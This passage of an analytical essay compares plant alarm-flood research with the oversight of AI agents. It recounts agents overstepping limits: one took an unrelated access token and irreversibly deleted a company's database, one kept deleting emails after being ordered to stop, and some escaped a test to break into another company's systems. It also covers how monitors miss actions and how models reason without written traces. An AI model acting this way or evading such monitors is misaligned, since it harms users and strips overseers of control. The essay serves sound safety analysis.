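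Chemical Processing concludes that the EEMUA and ISA limits are conservative and that experienced operators could probably handle more. That may be right for alarms alone, but operators also monitor the plant, adjust the controls, talk to colleagues and do administrative work. The article says that alarm rates mean little without an assumption about these other tasks. If the 49-second estimate is more accurate for a plant upset, even an operator with no other tasks could handle only about 12 alarms in ten minutes.

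In either case, operators cannot keep up with 100 alarms in ten minutes, which would take 43 minutes to handle even at 26 seconds each. The Energy Institute reports that operators facing as few as ten alarms a minute quickly abandon the alarm list and look for another way to solve the problem. It also reports that operators at the Longford gas plant in Australia, where explosions killed two people in 1998, received 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them. One incident there produced 8,500 alarms at 12 a minute, or nearly 12 hours of continuous alarms.

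### Diagnosing a fault

An operator can respond to every alarm and still not find out what is wrong. Suppose a cooling-water pump stops. The first alarm might be for low water flow, followed by high temperatures in two vessels and then high pressure in a third. An operator who treats these as separate problems might turn down a heater and open a vent, taking 26 seconds over each, while the pump stays off. Recognising the common cause would let them start the spare pump, which would clear most of the alarms.

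The Louisiana experiments measured how quickly and accurately people responded to alarms, so they are little help in estimating how long people take to recognise that several alarms share a cause. Bridges and colleagues allow ten minutes for a decision that needs diagnosis, about 23 times the slowest average response time in those experiments.

Nuclear engineers use time-reliability curves to estimate the probability that a crew has not correctly diagnosed a fault by a given time after noticing that something is abnormal. This probability falls over time. A widely used curve comes from Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which dates from the early 1980s, when operators worked with paper procedures and analogue dials.

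Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Some Insights for Assessing Diagnosis Error Probabilities of Operators in Advanced MCRs*, updated this curve for computerised main control rooms (MCRs). They took the handbook's probabilities as a starting estimate and adjusted them with results from simulators, using Bayes' rule. Their updated values include these:

| Time available | Chance of missing the diagnosis (median) | 5th to 95th percentile |
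|---|---|---|
| 4 min | 9.9% | 2.8% to 27% |
| 12 min | 5.5% | 1.2% to 18% |
| 20 min | 2.3% | 0.3% to 9.2% |
| 25 min | 1.4% | 0.15% to 7.1% |
| 32 min | 0.07% | 0.003% to 1.3% |
| 50 min | 0.02% | 0.0006% to 0.4% |
| 100 min | 0.007% | 0.0002% to 0.2% |

The updated probabilities are lower than the handbook's for times under 10 minutes, higher between 10 and 30 minutes, and about the same beyond that. The median drops about twentyfold between 25 and 32 minutes. There is no apparent reason why operators would improve so suddenly, so the drop is probably an effect of the update, which raised the values just before 30 minutes and hardly changed those after.

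The curve's median failure probability at 32 minutes is almost 150 times lower than the 0.1 that process plants usually assume for an operator's response to an alarm. Anyone who relied on the curve alone would conclude that an operator with half an hour to respond is extremely reliable.

### What simulator crews did with their time

The crews whose results went into the update were often much less reliable than that. Nine crews worked through accidents in a Korean simulator and 14 in the Halden laboratory's. The accidents included a loss of coolant, a ruptured steam generator tube and a total loss of feedwater. Kim and colleagues analysed 18 tasks from these runs, each with a time limit for reaching the correct decision. In three cases, two tasks had the same time limit and very different results:

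| Time available | Failures on one task | Failures on another task | Median from the updated curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 min | 7 of 7 crews | 0 of 7 | 9.9% |
| 32 min | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.07% |
| 100 min | 9 of 9 | 0 of 7 | 0.007% |

(For the first of these tasks, the paper's text gives 14 failures out of 14 instead of 7 out of 7. Either way, every crew failed.)

Kim and colleagues explain why every crew failed two of the tasks. In the 100-minute task, the crews had no procedure or training for what they needed to do, and no indicators pointed them to it. In the 4-minute task, an instrument gave false information, and the crews had never experienced the situation.

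Across all 18 tasks, crews with more time did no better. They failed in 16 of 77 attempts (21%) when they had 25 minutes or less, and in 22 of 101 (22%) when they had 32 minutes or more. The tasks differed in difficulty, so extra time may still help. Four tasks accounted for 30 of the 38 failures, while nobody failed on nine of the others. When a procedure is missing or an instrument is wrong, a second crew will probably fail for the same reason as the first.

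The curve does not suit a task like the one that all nine crews failed. In the NRC's method, such failures belong under P_c, the chance of a mistake despite having enough time. Defenders of the curve could reply that it describes normal conditions and that analysts are supposed to adjust it for bad ones. Kim and colleagues estimated some of these adjustments, but they are too small to explain such a failure. When crews had 20 to 40 minutes, poor teamwork made failure about three times as likely. The largest factor, about nine, was for a combination of changes in stress, training and time pressure. At 100 minutes, it would take a factor of more than 7,000 to raise the curve's probability to even 50%.

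A few crews ran out of time. Two of them had between 10 and 30 minutes but reached the correct diagnosis too late. One worked slowly even though conditions were good, and the other spent time discussing something unrelated.

The tasks with no failures don't confirm the curve either, because so few crews attempted them. In these cases, Kim and colleagues chose the failure probability p that would give an even chance of seeing no failures in n attempts:

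(1 − p)^n = 0.5.

With nine crews, p is 7.4%. The curve's value for 50 minutes is about 0.017%, or one failure in 6,000 attempts. Nine successes in a row are compatible with either value. The very low probabilities at long times are therefore based mostly on the handbook's original estimates.

Reports on real incidents also suggest that time pressure is only part of the problem. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the NRC (Kelly and Boring, 2009), summarises the human errors that 40 NRC inspection teams identified. Procedure problems appeared in 65% of cases and training problems in 40%, but workload in only 10%.

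### Helping operators through an alarm flood

More recently, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues tested whether better tools help (*Managing the unexpected*, 2025). They put 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, in charge of a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had a basic alarm system, and a second had one that filtered out less important alarms. A third also had procedures on screen instead of on paper, and a fourth had all of this plus advice from an AI system.

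Each participant faced three faults. The first two involved the pressure in a methanol tank and didn't cause an alarm flood. The third, a failure of the cooling for the reactor's product, did. The participant couldn't repair the cooling from the control room and had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, until a colleague in the plant could repair the cooling.

Better alarms made little difference in the first two faults. During the flood, the group with filtered alarms made fewer errors than the basic group (p = 0.034) and kept the reactor under control for longer. They were no quicker to take the first step, switching the cooling to manual, and the simulator recorded a similar number of alarms in both groups. The improvement therefore seems to have come from what they did after that step. Putting the procedures on screen did not clearly improve results further during the flood.

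This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Amazu and colleagues made about 30 comparisons between the first two groups, so we would expect one or two to reach p < 0.05 by chance. Also, most participants were students, and the Louisiana results suggest that students and professionals differ most when alarms come quickly.

Amazu and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a plant's ordinary records could predict a correct response, without attaching eye trackers or other sensors to operators. These records include, for example, how soon someone acts, how many displays they open and how many alarms they acknowledge. The researchers fitted two statistical models and found that some measures helped predict the outcome.

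Such measures need careful interpretation, because acknowledging an alarm takes one click and doesn't show whether the person has understood it. Amazu and colleagues suggest that acknowledging many alarms can be a sign that someone has missed the critical one. But during the flood, the group with filtered alarms acknowledged more alarms than the basic group and did better.

### The Milford Haven explosion

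At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, operators had hours to prevent an explosion. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* summarises the official investigation. On the morning of 24 July 1994, a severe electrical storm disturbed several parts of the refinery. Lightning started a fire at the crude distillation unit, which the refinery then shut down. During the morning, staff also shut down every unit of the neighbouring Pembroke Cracking Company except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products.

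In that unit, a control valve had closed the outlet of a vessel, but the control system showed the valve as open. Flammable liquid kept flowing in until the vessel was full, then escaped through the pressure relief system into the pipes leading to the flare, which burns off unwanted gas. Those pipes could not handle so much liquid, and one broke. About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped, reached an ignition source about 110 metres away and exploded, some five hours after the trouble began. The explosion also disabled the flare system, so the safest course was to let the fires burn, which they did until Tuesday evening.

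Five hours is ten times as long as the nuclear 30-minute rule requires. But the operators had a false reading from the valve, and their screens gave no overview of the process. Liquid was flowing into the vessel and none was flowing out, so it would eventually fill up, whatever the valve's indicator showed. To notice this, the operators had to compare the flows, and they were trying to do so amid a flood of alarms that, according to HSE, made their response less effective.

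HSE also criticises the attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. The operators needed to find out where the liquid was going to carry on safely, but they could have decided to shut down without knowing which valve had closed.

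## How fast do AI agents act, and how many run at once?

An AI agent works as fast as its model can write commands and other software can carry them out. Harm can follow a command almost at once, because nothing has to build up first, as liquid does in a tank. Many agents finish a task in under a minute, while others work for days. One laboratory has run about 10,000 agents on a single problem.

### How long agents work alone

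Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use drew on two sets of records. The Claude Code records cover whole sessions, so they show how long each turn lasted. The other set is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. It covers many more kinds of work, but it contains only isolated calls, so it can't show how long an agent ran or what a series of actions accomplished.

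The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the fall was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February, and partly because people came back from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

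Turns get shorter when a faster model finishes the same task sooner and longer when users set harder tasks, so turn length doesn't measure speed. Anthropic also offers a mode in which its Opus 4.6 model writes 2.5 times as fast as usual, so an agent can suddenly speed up without any change to the model.

Short and long turns are hard to supervise for different reasons. Operators in the training videos spent an average of 49 seconds on an alarm, slightly longer than a 45-second turn. At that pace, about half of all turns would end before a person had dealt with a problem that arose at the start. A 45-minute turn leaves more time to respond, but someone has to keep watching work that is mostly going well. Some runs are now far longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes a 48-hour session in which Anthropic left its models to design proteins on their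 own.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. As with approvals, a slow reply only delays the work. But Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

Anthropic had Claude judge from the context of each tool call whether a person was involved and whether the action could be undone. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% appeared to have some kind of human involvement. Only 0.8% appeared to take an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer.

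The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The share also fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. However, a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Some of the riskiest calls seem to have been security tests rather than real work.

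In a sample this large, 0.8% is still about 8,000 actions. The study does not report how many of these had a person involved. If involvement were equally common for reversible and irreversible actions, nobody would have been involved in about 2,200 of the 8,000. Some irreversible actions are harmless, such as most emails to customers. A reversible action may still do a lot of damage before someone undoes it, as happened at PocketOS.

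### The PocketOS database deletion

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. Railway, which hosted the database, confirmed the deletion and described the recovery in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

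| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April, afternoon | During a routine task in a test copy of the software, the agent runs into a credential that doesn't match. It tries to fix this by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at Railway. |
| Before the deletion | The agent looks for an access token, a string of characters that works as a key. It finds one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also permits deletions. |
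| The deletion | The agent sends one call to Railway's API, the interface through which other software gives Railway commands. The live database and its backups disappear in nine seconds. |
| Within ten minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, publicly on X. |
| Saturday 25 April | People arrive to collect rental cars, and the firms have no record of them. PocketOS goes back to a three-month-old backup, and Crane helps customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. |
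| More than 30 hours after the deletion | Crane publishes his account. Railway still can't say whether it can recover the data. |
| Sunday 26 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data. |

Sources disagree on the date of the deletion. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives 24 April, which fits Crane's reference to a Friday afternoon. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, puts it on the Saturday, when Crane published his post. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage, but that was only the time that had passed when Crane wrote. The same article says recovery took two days.

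The nine seconds cover only the deletion itself. Crane doesn't say how much time passed between the credential problem and the call. That earlier interval matters more to a supervisor, because the agent's search for a key in an unrelated file was a warning sign that someone could have acted on. Once the agent had sent the call, even someone who noticed at once could not have prevented the loss, because, according to Abdelwahab, the API ran such deletions immediately and offered no way to undo them.

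The damage resulted from missing safeguards as well as speed. The result would probably have been the same if the deletion had taken nine minutes, because nobody had an alert and the API had no cancel command. Requiring a person's confirmation would have made the agent wait, even if the deletion itself took only nine seconds. Railway's dashboard, which people use, already delayed the same deletion by 48 hours, and Railway has since extended that delay to the API.

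A confirmation might not have prevented the deletion, though. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. Live Science cautions that a model produces such explanations to fit the conversation, so they are weak evidence of what went wrong. But if the explanation is correct, a request for approval might have described the volume as test data, and a busy person might have agreed.

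Railway also kept the customer's backups in the same volume as the data, so one call deleted both. If a copy from the previous night had been stored elsewhere, PocketOS would have lost a day of bookings rather than three months. Railway had its own disaster backups at another site, but according to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable on screen. The display misled people about the state of the system, as happened with the valve at Milford Haven.

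Crane and Railway disagree about whether a token's access could be limited. Crane says that every Railway token could do anything in the account. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but that the page for creating them didn't make the right choice obvious. According to Computing, some people who responded to Crane's post blamed PocketOS as well. The Daily WTF also questioned PocketOS's decision to store the token in its code.

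Leib reports that both Crane and Cooper said the repair took about 30 minutes once they were in contact. It therefore seems to have taken most of the two days to get the problem to someone who could fix it. But Crane posted a public alert within ten minutes, and his account quotes a reply from Cooper, so it is unclear why the repair didn't begin sooner. In the NRC's terms, this looks like a failure of coordination between teams rather than a failure of detection.

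### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, was using an agent called OpenClaw to sort her inbox when she noticed that it was doing harm but could not stop it. OpenClaw is open-source, was released in November 2025 and runs on the user's own computer. It can manage email, run programs and connect to chat apps such as WhatsApp (Krebs on Security, 2026).

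Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to, according to her messages, which Willison (2026) reproduces. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of the record so that the model can continue. Yue says the condensed record no longer contained her instruction. The agent then began to clear out old emails.

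At 6:00 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop and not do anything, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one to trash every email older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini it was on.

Yue gave a clear order within about a minute of her first question, which is quick for someone who also had to work out what was happening. The order had no effect because of how OpenClaw handled it. According to another user, whose explanation PC Gamer reports, sending the word "stop" on its own aborts whatever the agent is doing. The software presumably passed Yue's longer messages on as ordinary text rather than as commands.

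The developers soon added more stop commands. According to the release notes for OpenClaw (2026), a test version numbered for 24 February accepts "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". The phrase must still stand alone, so Yue's message at 6:02 might not work even now, but the one at 6:01 would have stopped the agent. Accepting more phrases is a considerable improvement because someone in a hurry may not remember the exact words.

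Here a working stop would have saved some of the emails, because the agent was removing them in batches. If, to use invented numbers, it ran a command every ten seconds and each command removed 20 emails, it would have removed 360 in the three minutes between Yue's first question and her last order. At PocketOS, one command did all the damage, so even a perfect stop button would have been useless once the agent had sent it.

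### Nine seconds and 20 minutes

The PocketOS deletion was far shorter than the times that plant engineers work with:

| Interval | Length | Multiple of nine seconds |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion | 9 s | 1 |
| Typical limit for a complete automatic trip | 10 s | 1.1 |
| Professional operators, average per alarm | 19 to 26 s | 2 to 3 |
| Median Claude Code turn | 45 s | 5 |
| Time for a simple decision in Bridges and colleagues' method | 5 min | 33 |
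| Recommended window for a safety alarm | 20 to 30 min | 133 to 200 |
| 99.9th percentile of Claude Code turns | over 45 min | over 300 |

A plant that follows the 20-to-30-minute recommendation gives its operator about 130 to 200 times as long as the deletion took. Plant equipment reacting at its usual speed could not have saved the database either, because a trip that took the full ten seconds would have come too late.

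This compares one very fast incident with a general design rule, so it doesn't show that agents usually leave people nine seconds to respond. OpenClaw's deletions went on for minutes. Plants also have fast hazards, but their engineers look for them in advance and install trips. At PocketOS, nobody had worked out that a key for managing web domains could also erase the company's data.

### Thousands of agents at once

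Agents can also run in large groups. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an unusual enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes how they picked out 3,500 candidate enzymes and narrowed these to the 20 most compelling. (A researcher says that his own unpublished work contains essentially the same finding, but that dispute doesn't affect the scale of the search.)

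If all 950 agents ran the whole time, they worked for

950 × 21 = 19,950 agent-hours,

or about ten years of full-time work for one person. But that may overstate how much they did. Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours* reports that the search processed 210 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Spread over 19,950 hours, this is only about three tokens a second per agent. Many of the agents were probably waiting for searches to finish, or ran for only part of the 21 hours. Anthropic itself says that such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months, which is much less than ten years.

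OpenAI ran a much larger group the same month. Its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once, and the solution came 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. A related problem had needed nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours.

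These totals give rough rates:

| | All agents | Per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 8.5 a second | 1 every 20 minutes |
| Tokens written | 410,000 a second | 41 a second |

The rates per agent assume that all 10,000 ran for the full 88 hours. If fewer did, the rate per agent was higher. The agents must also have taken more actions than they sent messages, because they could run code and look things up. At 41 tokens a second, a model would need two or three seconds to write a 100-token command, roughly the length of the one that deleted PocketOS's database.

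OpenAI's researchers gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group to use in new prompts. When a further-trained version of the model became available during the run, they moved the agents to it. A single decision could therefore change the behaviour of thousands of agents.

The run was also safer than its size might suggest. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated the agents, and they read from a stored copy of the internet. Such an agent has far less opportunity to cause harm than one with access to a company's live database, however fast it works.

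The number of AI agents that exist can be much larger than the number that are active. Krebs on Security reported that Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents within a week, but they had posted little more than 100,000 messages, or about one for every 15 agents.

Usage figures are more informative. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, from roughly 235,000 people, that ran between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If those 235,000 people all did so, then on average

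235,000 × 20 / 168 ≈ 28,000

of them would be using it at any moment, since a week has 168 hours. The true number could be quite different, because the sample wasn't a count of current users and one person can run several agents.

That would be almost three times as many as in OpenAI's group, but about 28,000 people share the work of supervising them, and each knows what they asked for. OpenAI's agents sent about 5,100 messages every ten minutes in a single project. Most of these presumably needed no human attention. If one in 500 had needed it, people would have had about ten messages to deal with every ten minutes, the rate at which an alarm flood begins in a plant.

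## What could serve as an alarm for an AI agent?

The high-level alarm on a tank depends on four things. A gauge measures the level continuously. The level has a known limit, the top of the tank. Engineers can work out how fast the level rises towards that limit, so an alarm at 80% gives the operator a predictable number of minutes. Finally, the operator has a defined response, such as closing the feed valve, and HSE expects the alarm to guide the operator towards it.

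An AI agent has no gauge of this kind. Instead, a monitor can alert a person when something looks wrong. A monitor is software that examines the agent's actions or reasoning, and it is often an AI model itself. Few of the signals available to a monitor have all four properties, and they most often lack the predictable approach.

### How an agent differs from a tank

An agent's software can record every tool call exactly, but no instrument measures how harmful a call is, because harm depends on context. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of an agent uploading code, which is routine if the code goes to the team's private store but a leak if the same command sends it to a public one.

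An agent's limit is also vague. A tank overflows at the same level whoever is on shift, but an agent's limit is whatever the user has authorised, and users rarely spell that out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

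An alarm can sound when a tank is 80% full, before it overflows, but a deletion has no similar intermediate stage. At PocketOS, an alert triggered by the agent's call would have come at the same moment as the harm. The agent's earlier search for a key was a warning sign, and Anthropic has seen its own agents do the same after a login failed. But an operator can't use a search for keys to estimate how long is left, as they could with a rising tank level, because the harmful command might follow in two seconds or never.

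A defined response is easier to provide. In Claude Code's auto mode, a monitor checks risky actions before they run. If it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person has to decide. This is quite close to a plant alarm because it has an easily counted measure, a fixed limit and a set response. However, it counts blocked actions rather than harm, so an agent whose first dangerous action gets past the monitor may never reach the limit.

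### Which signals come early enough

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes between monitoring a system during use and investigating an incident afterwards. The same signal can serve either purpose, depending on when a person or system reads it.

| Signal | Possible limit | Can it warn before the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Content of an action | What the user authorised | Yes, if the action waits for a check |
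| Permissions | What the task needs | Yes, when the agent requests or finds access it doesn't need |
| Spending | A budget | Yes, if the cost builds up gradually |
| Rate of actions | The usual rate for the task | Only if the harm takes many actions |
| Volume of data touched | The amount the task should affect | Yes, if software counts it before the command runs |
| Written reasoning | None that is measurable | Yes, if the agent writes down its plan before acting |

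Spending is the closest equivalent to a tank level. In an invented example, an agent has a $500 budget, with an alert at $400, and spends $2 a minute. The alert comes 50 minutes before the money runs out. If 100 copies share the budget, they spend $200 a minute and the alert comes 30 seconds before the money runs out. With a single $500 purchase there is no warning, and if the supplier reports charges only once an hour, the alert may come after the money has been spent.

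An alarm based on the rate of actions has a similar weakness. It could have caught OpenClaw's repeated email deletions, but not the single call that made PocketOS lose everything. Agents also normally act fast, so a high rate is weak evidence of trouble.

The volume of an agent's actions and the permissions involved can be more useful because software can sometimes check them before the agent acts. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to kill processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. In another case, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control. The mismatch was visible before anyone had misused the access. At PocketOS, a permissions check would have found that the key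 allowed the deletion, so it would have helped only if someone had also recorded that the key was meant for web domains.

The most general approach is to judge the content of an action, and Anthropic has published figures on how well this works. Its auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in its own project without a check, since users can review and reverse such edits. Most other actions go to a monitor, a language model that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The monitor first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, and is set to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it reasons about the case before making a final decision.

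In a sample of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the quick check wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second look cut this to 0.4%. Anthropic also tested the monitor on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, when one user asked for a tidier code submission, the monitor treated the request as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

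### Agents that pause to ask

An agent can avoid some of these errors by asking the user what they meant. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns by why the agent had stopped. The most common reason (35%) was to offer the user a choice between approaches. In 12% of turns, the agent needed a password or other access, and in 11% it stopped to get approval before acting.

When an agent pauses, the person still has time to intervene, but the pause depends on the agent recognising its own uncertainty. A tank gauge reads high even if nobody suspects a problem, whereas an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. The PocketOS agent ran into a credential problem, a common reason for stopping, but carried on. If its later explanation is correct, it did not ask because it wrongly believed that only the test copy was at risk, and the same belief made the deletion dangerous.

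Training agents to ask more often would catch more of these cases, but it would also produce more unnecessary questions. People seem to take some questions more seriously than others. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to run individual commands. The gap suggests that users read the plans. It doesn't show that they spot danger better in a plan, because some of the rejected plans were probably just not what the user wanted.

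### Why most alerts would be false

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents take a million actions and 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It then produces

10 × 0.9 = 9 true alerts

and

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

The share of alerts that are real is

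9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%,

or about one in 112. Someone who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 99% of the time and would let all the harm through.

Changing one figure at a time shows what matters most:

| Case (invented) | True alerts | False alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Monitor catches every harmful action | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
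| Monitor wrongly flags only 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |
| Agents take 1 harmful action instead of 10 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.09% |

Catching more harmful actions barely changes the share of alerts that are real, while cutting false alerts tenfold raises it about ninefold. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about nine in every million harmless actions. Safer agents make the problem worse for the reviewer, because true alerts become rarer while false alerts remain as common as before.

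With auto mode's measured rates of 0.4% false blocks and 83% caught, the same million actions would produce about 4,000 false alerts and 8 true ones. Anthropic avoids sending most of these alerts to a person. After a false block, the agent normally just has to retry once, and the person is notified only if blocks accumulate. But at a 0.4% false-block rate, a well-behaved agent would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions, so on very long tasks some handovers to a person would be false alerts.

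False alerts also cause problems when the response is automatic. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it warned that extra security checks could sometimes slow or stop legitimate work (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). Plants face the same trade-off with unnecessary trips. They can use alarm rationalisation to remove alarms that aren't useful, but this is harder for a monitor that must assess actions nobody listed in advance.

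An experiment suggests that people who approve agents' actions become less likely to refuse a dangerous one after a long series of harmless requests. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

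The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. People may also be more alert when software has already marked an action as suspicious, but they may not stay that way for long if only one alert in 112 is real.

### Written reasoning in late 2026

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, in text called a chain of thought. This text could give the earliest warning, since an agent might write that it plans to use someone else's key before it has looked for one. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than checking only actions and outputs.

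By December 2026, several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which is based on tests of new models before their release. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

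One of these properties is how much of its reasoning a model needs to write down, because a monitor can't read reasoning that was never written. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the figure was at most about 6 minutes.

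Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for the causes by studying how well OpenAI's models reason without writing and how well models can control what they write when told to. Models that had learned to predict text better in initial training reasoned better without writing, as did models with some design changes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, could increase control over the written text, as could training on text from other models. The researchers call both measures imperfect stand-ins for how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent.

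In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning, which it called good news for monitoring. It also found that this control decreased with more training after the initial stage. But Wang and colleagues' result soon suggested the opposite for reinforcement learning, so the March finding is no longer very reassuring.

Even when the reasoning is informative, a monitor may fail to use it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold, the last being that the monitor catches the harm. As a hypothetical example, if each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold about 59% of the time.

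The text may also not reach the person who has to take over. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed what AI companies showed their customers and found that OpenAI gave them summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text, while some of Anthropic's strongest models left it out by default. A warning might therefore reach the developer's own monitor but not the customer's staff.

Written reasoning remains very valuable as a record after an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research led an outside investigation, which he said would have been greatly hindered without transcripts of the agents' reasoning, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

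The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. They tried it on three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, each for a different reason, and monitoring improved in all three. Because these models had been deliberately degraded, the results don't show that the method would keep up with the changes AISI found in the most capable models.

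### AI monitors as the first reader

One reply is that an AI monitor can read all of the agents' actions and written reasoning as fast as they produce them, so people don't need to read the output themselves. Developers already rely on such monitors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that since the Hugging Face incident, the company has monitored all internal deployments in which its models use tools.

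There is fairly strong evidence that such a monitor is a better first reviewer than a person. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it had let through. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, barely more than auto mode alone. Anthropic was arguing for making auto mode the default, so an independent repeat would be useful, but the gap is too large for a small design flaw to explain.

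The monitor failed 11% of the time here and 17% of the time on real cases of overstepping, a little worse than the 10% that plant engineers usually assume for an operator responding to an alarm. The testers, who had to approve commands one after another, failed 86% of the time. People are much worse at this than at answering a well-designed alarm, which is a very different task.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes how monitoring can trigger automated safeguards and human review. When a monitor blocks an action by itself, it works like an automatic trip, and stopping the action doesn't depend on how fast a person responds. When it alerts a person, it shortens only the time to detect the problem, and the person still has to understand it, decide what to do and act.

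Suppose a supervisor takes five minutes to notice a problem, five more to understand it and decide what to do, and half a minute to act. A monitor that detects the problem in one second cuts the total from ten and a half minutes to about five and a half. This changes the outcome only when the window for intervening falls between those two times. At PocketOS the window was nine seconds, so a supervisor would have been too late even with instant detection.

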